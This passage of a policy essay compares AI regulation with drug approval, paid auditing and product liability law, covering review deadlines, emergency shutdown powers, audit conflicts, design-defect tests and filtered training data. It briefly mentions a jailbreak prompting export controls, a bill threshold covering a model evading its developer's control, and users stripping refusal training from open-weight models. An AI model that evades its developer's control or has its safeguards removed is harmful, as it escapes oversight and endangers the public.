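The example of beta blockers is weaker than critics suggest. One beta blocker, practolol, turned out to cause serious damage to the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The FDA's 1981 approval of timolol relied on a large Norwegian trial published only that April. Earlier trials had pointed the same way, so the FDA's caution may still have led to deaths, but the figure of 10,000 a year is not reliable. Peltzman's count may also overstate the loss, since some of the drugs that disappeared may have been useless. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products from before 1962, it found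 more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

Governments can also reduce delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for deadlines on its reviews. Review times fell by about half over the following decade. But in 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data.

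The argument about delay applies to AI in some form. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules for AI medical devices could keep useful tools from patients and help foreign competitors. If a government holds back a model that finds software flaws, the flaws stay open longer. But the delays under discussion are much shorter than in medicine. A drug often takes around ten years to go from its first human trial to market, while the American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension.

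A sixty-day review would still matter to a company whose model may be overtaken in six months, because it would take up a third of the model's time in the lead. Officials could limit the harm to everyone else by letting vetted defenders use the model during the review, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The FDA similarly lets some seriously ill patients take a drug before approval. A short delay is easier to justify for an open-weight model, because a regulator that approves one by mistake can't recall it.

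### Who decides, and by what standard

An official who can block a model without showing that it failed a defined test can also block it for other reasons. Anthropic's case makes this a real concern. The administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, then used export controls against its models four months later. A jailbreak gave the administration a reason for the controls, but there was no published standard for judging whether they were proportionate.

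In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government use such powers to block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control, and only a judge could order the suspension.

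These limits would make abuse harder, but they would also reverse the burden of proof. The FDA can refuse a drug because the company hasn't shown that it is safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that a disaster was imminent, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading developers caused damage on the scale of the bill's thresholds. The blogger thezvi called the draft unacceptable because it would override important state laws in return for little enforcement.

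Fixed standards and deadlines would restrain officials without shifting the burden so far. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards in advance. The American AI Security Act would let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline, much as a company can start a drug trial after 30 days if the FDA hasn't objected. But to sell a drug, a company must wait for the FDA's decision, even if it is late.

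### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Supporters of outside audits often use aviation to make their case. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that state senator Josh Becker asked whether people would board an aeroplane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. His bill would require major developers to undergo independent verification.

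Aircraft certification is not fully independent in practice, because the FAA delegates parts of it to manufacturers' own employees, as it did with the 737 MAX. Those employees are paid by companies that want to deliver aircraft on time.

An outside auditor still has a conflict of interest if the company being audited chooses and pays it. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors became much more honest, and the factories reduced their pollution.

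American AI policy has so far adopted the weaker arrangement. Companies that signed the September accord have until 31 December to hire external auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that an independent committee, which will assess compliance, is due to meet by 31 January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and quotes Nat Purser, of an institute that wants compulsory audits, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Anthropic's draft would help by forbidding payments that depend on an audit's outcome, but a developer that could choose its evaluator could still replace a strict one with a lenient one.

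Random assignment would deal with that problem if there were enough auditors. Few people outside the companies can test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers also lack the security clearances needed to replace government reviews. Pollution auditors can compare their measurements with a legal limit, but AI auditors mostly check whether a company has kept its own promises.

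### Defective designs and safer alternatives

Even without such regulation, a person injured by a product can sue its manufacturer, and a court decides whether the product was defective. Most US states recognise three kinds of defect, though the details vary. A contaminated batch of valsartan has a *manufacturing defect*, because it differs from what the company meant to make. A *design defect* affects every unit. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate *warning*.

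In 1998 the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out a common test for design defects. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. If a $20 guard would prevent an average of $50 in injury costs for each saw sold, without making the saw less useful, a saw without the guard would probably be defective. A court could well decide otherwise if the guard made it impossible to cut most kinds of wood. Some states, including California, also let a plaintiff win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

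Drugs get special treatment under product liability law. The American Law Institute's 1965 summary of the law described some products as "unavoidably unsafe" and gave the rabies vaccine as an example. The vaccine could cause serious injuries, but untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it. A company that makes such a product properly and warns of its dangers is not strictly liable for the harm the product causes. California's Supreme Court extended this protection to all prescription drugs in 1988. Many other courts consider each drug separately and may ask whether the manufacturer could have made a safer one.

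A developer could argue that the ability to find software flaws is unavoidably unsafe in this sense, since defenders need it and nobody knows how to remove only the part that attackers use. The argument would be much weaker for nerve-agent recipes. The doctrine is also more acceptable for drugs because a doctor decides whether each patient should take the risk, a check that AI models would lack.

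### Whether a model is a product

An American plaintiff would first have to show that product liability applies to AI models. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished earlier cases that had held publishers liable for faulty aeronautical charts. It reasoned that a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass. A chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen resembles the book, but an agent that breaks into a computer is more like a tool.

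The law on chatbots is only beginning to develop. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, a court can presume them, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The court can also order the company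 to disclose evidence, which matters when the company holds nearly all the records.

The directive defines a defective product as one that does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges have to consider foreseeable uses of the product and its ability to keep learning. Unlike the American test, the directive does not require claimants to show an alternative design. Under the directive, a product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant couldn't win just by pointing to a competitor's filtered model.

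It leaves several gaps. It doesn't treat information itself as a product, so the mushroom-book problem could recur. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so some open-weight models will fall outside it. Companies can generally defend themselves by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Only individuals can claim, for harms such as injury, property damage and loss of personal data, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of investigating the attack.

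### A filtered model as the alternative design

The American test comes closest to creating a legal duty to keep dangerous capabilities out of AI models. If someone used an open-weight model to make a biological weapon and a victim sued the developer, the victim could argue that a reasonable developer would have filtered weapons-related biology out of the training data.

The victim would have good evidence that filtering takes little extra computation, since the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1 per cent. The developer would reply that the experiment used a much smaller model, and that nobody has published evidence of what filtering does to a commercial one. It would also argue that filtering makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers. The victim could answer that the developer could have released a filtered model to the public and given biologists a separate version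 under controls.

It would be harder to show that filtering would have prevented the attack, because a filtered model might have given the same help if the attacker had pasted research papers into the prompt. The defence would also argue that the attacker's crime, not the model, caused the harm. Courts are less likely to accept this when the crime was foreseeable, and developers now predict such misuse in detail in published reports. A company that has assessed its own model as able to help someone make a known weapon could hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable, so companies unfortunately have a reason to publish less.

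Two New York cases about factory machinery suggest how judges might think about safeguards that users can remove. In 1980 the state's highest court ruled for the maker of a plastics machine after the buyer had cut a hole in its safety gate, because the machine had been safe when sold and the maker was not responsible for the alteration. Six years later the same court let a case proceed against the makers of a forklift with a detachable overhead guard, because a jury might find that they had deliberately designed it to work without the guard. If someone removed an open-weight model's refusal training and harm followed, the developer would compare the training to the gate, which someone had to damage, while the victim would compare it to the detachable guard, since the developer had published the weights so that people could modify them.

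For a hosted model, the developer could argue that its design was already reasonable because it used classifiers and checked users' identities. The alternative design might then be a better classifier, which would leave the capability in the weights. The test in product liability law is whether the whole product was reasonably safe, so the law doesn't automatically favour removing a hazard over guarding against it.

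No reported decision appears to have settled whether a filtered model counts as a reasonable alternative design, whether publishing weights makes a developer responsible for what others do after fine-tuning them, or whether a dangerous capability can be unavoidably unsafe. A court could normally rule on these questions only after someone had been hurt.
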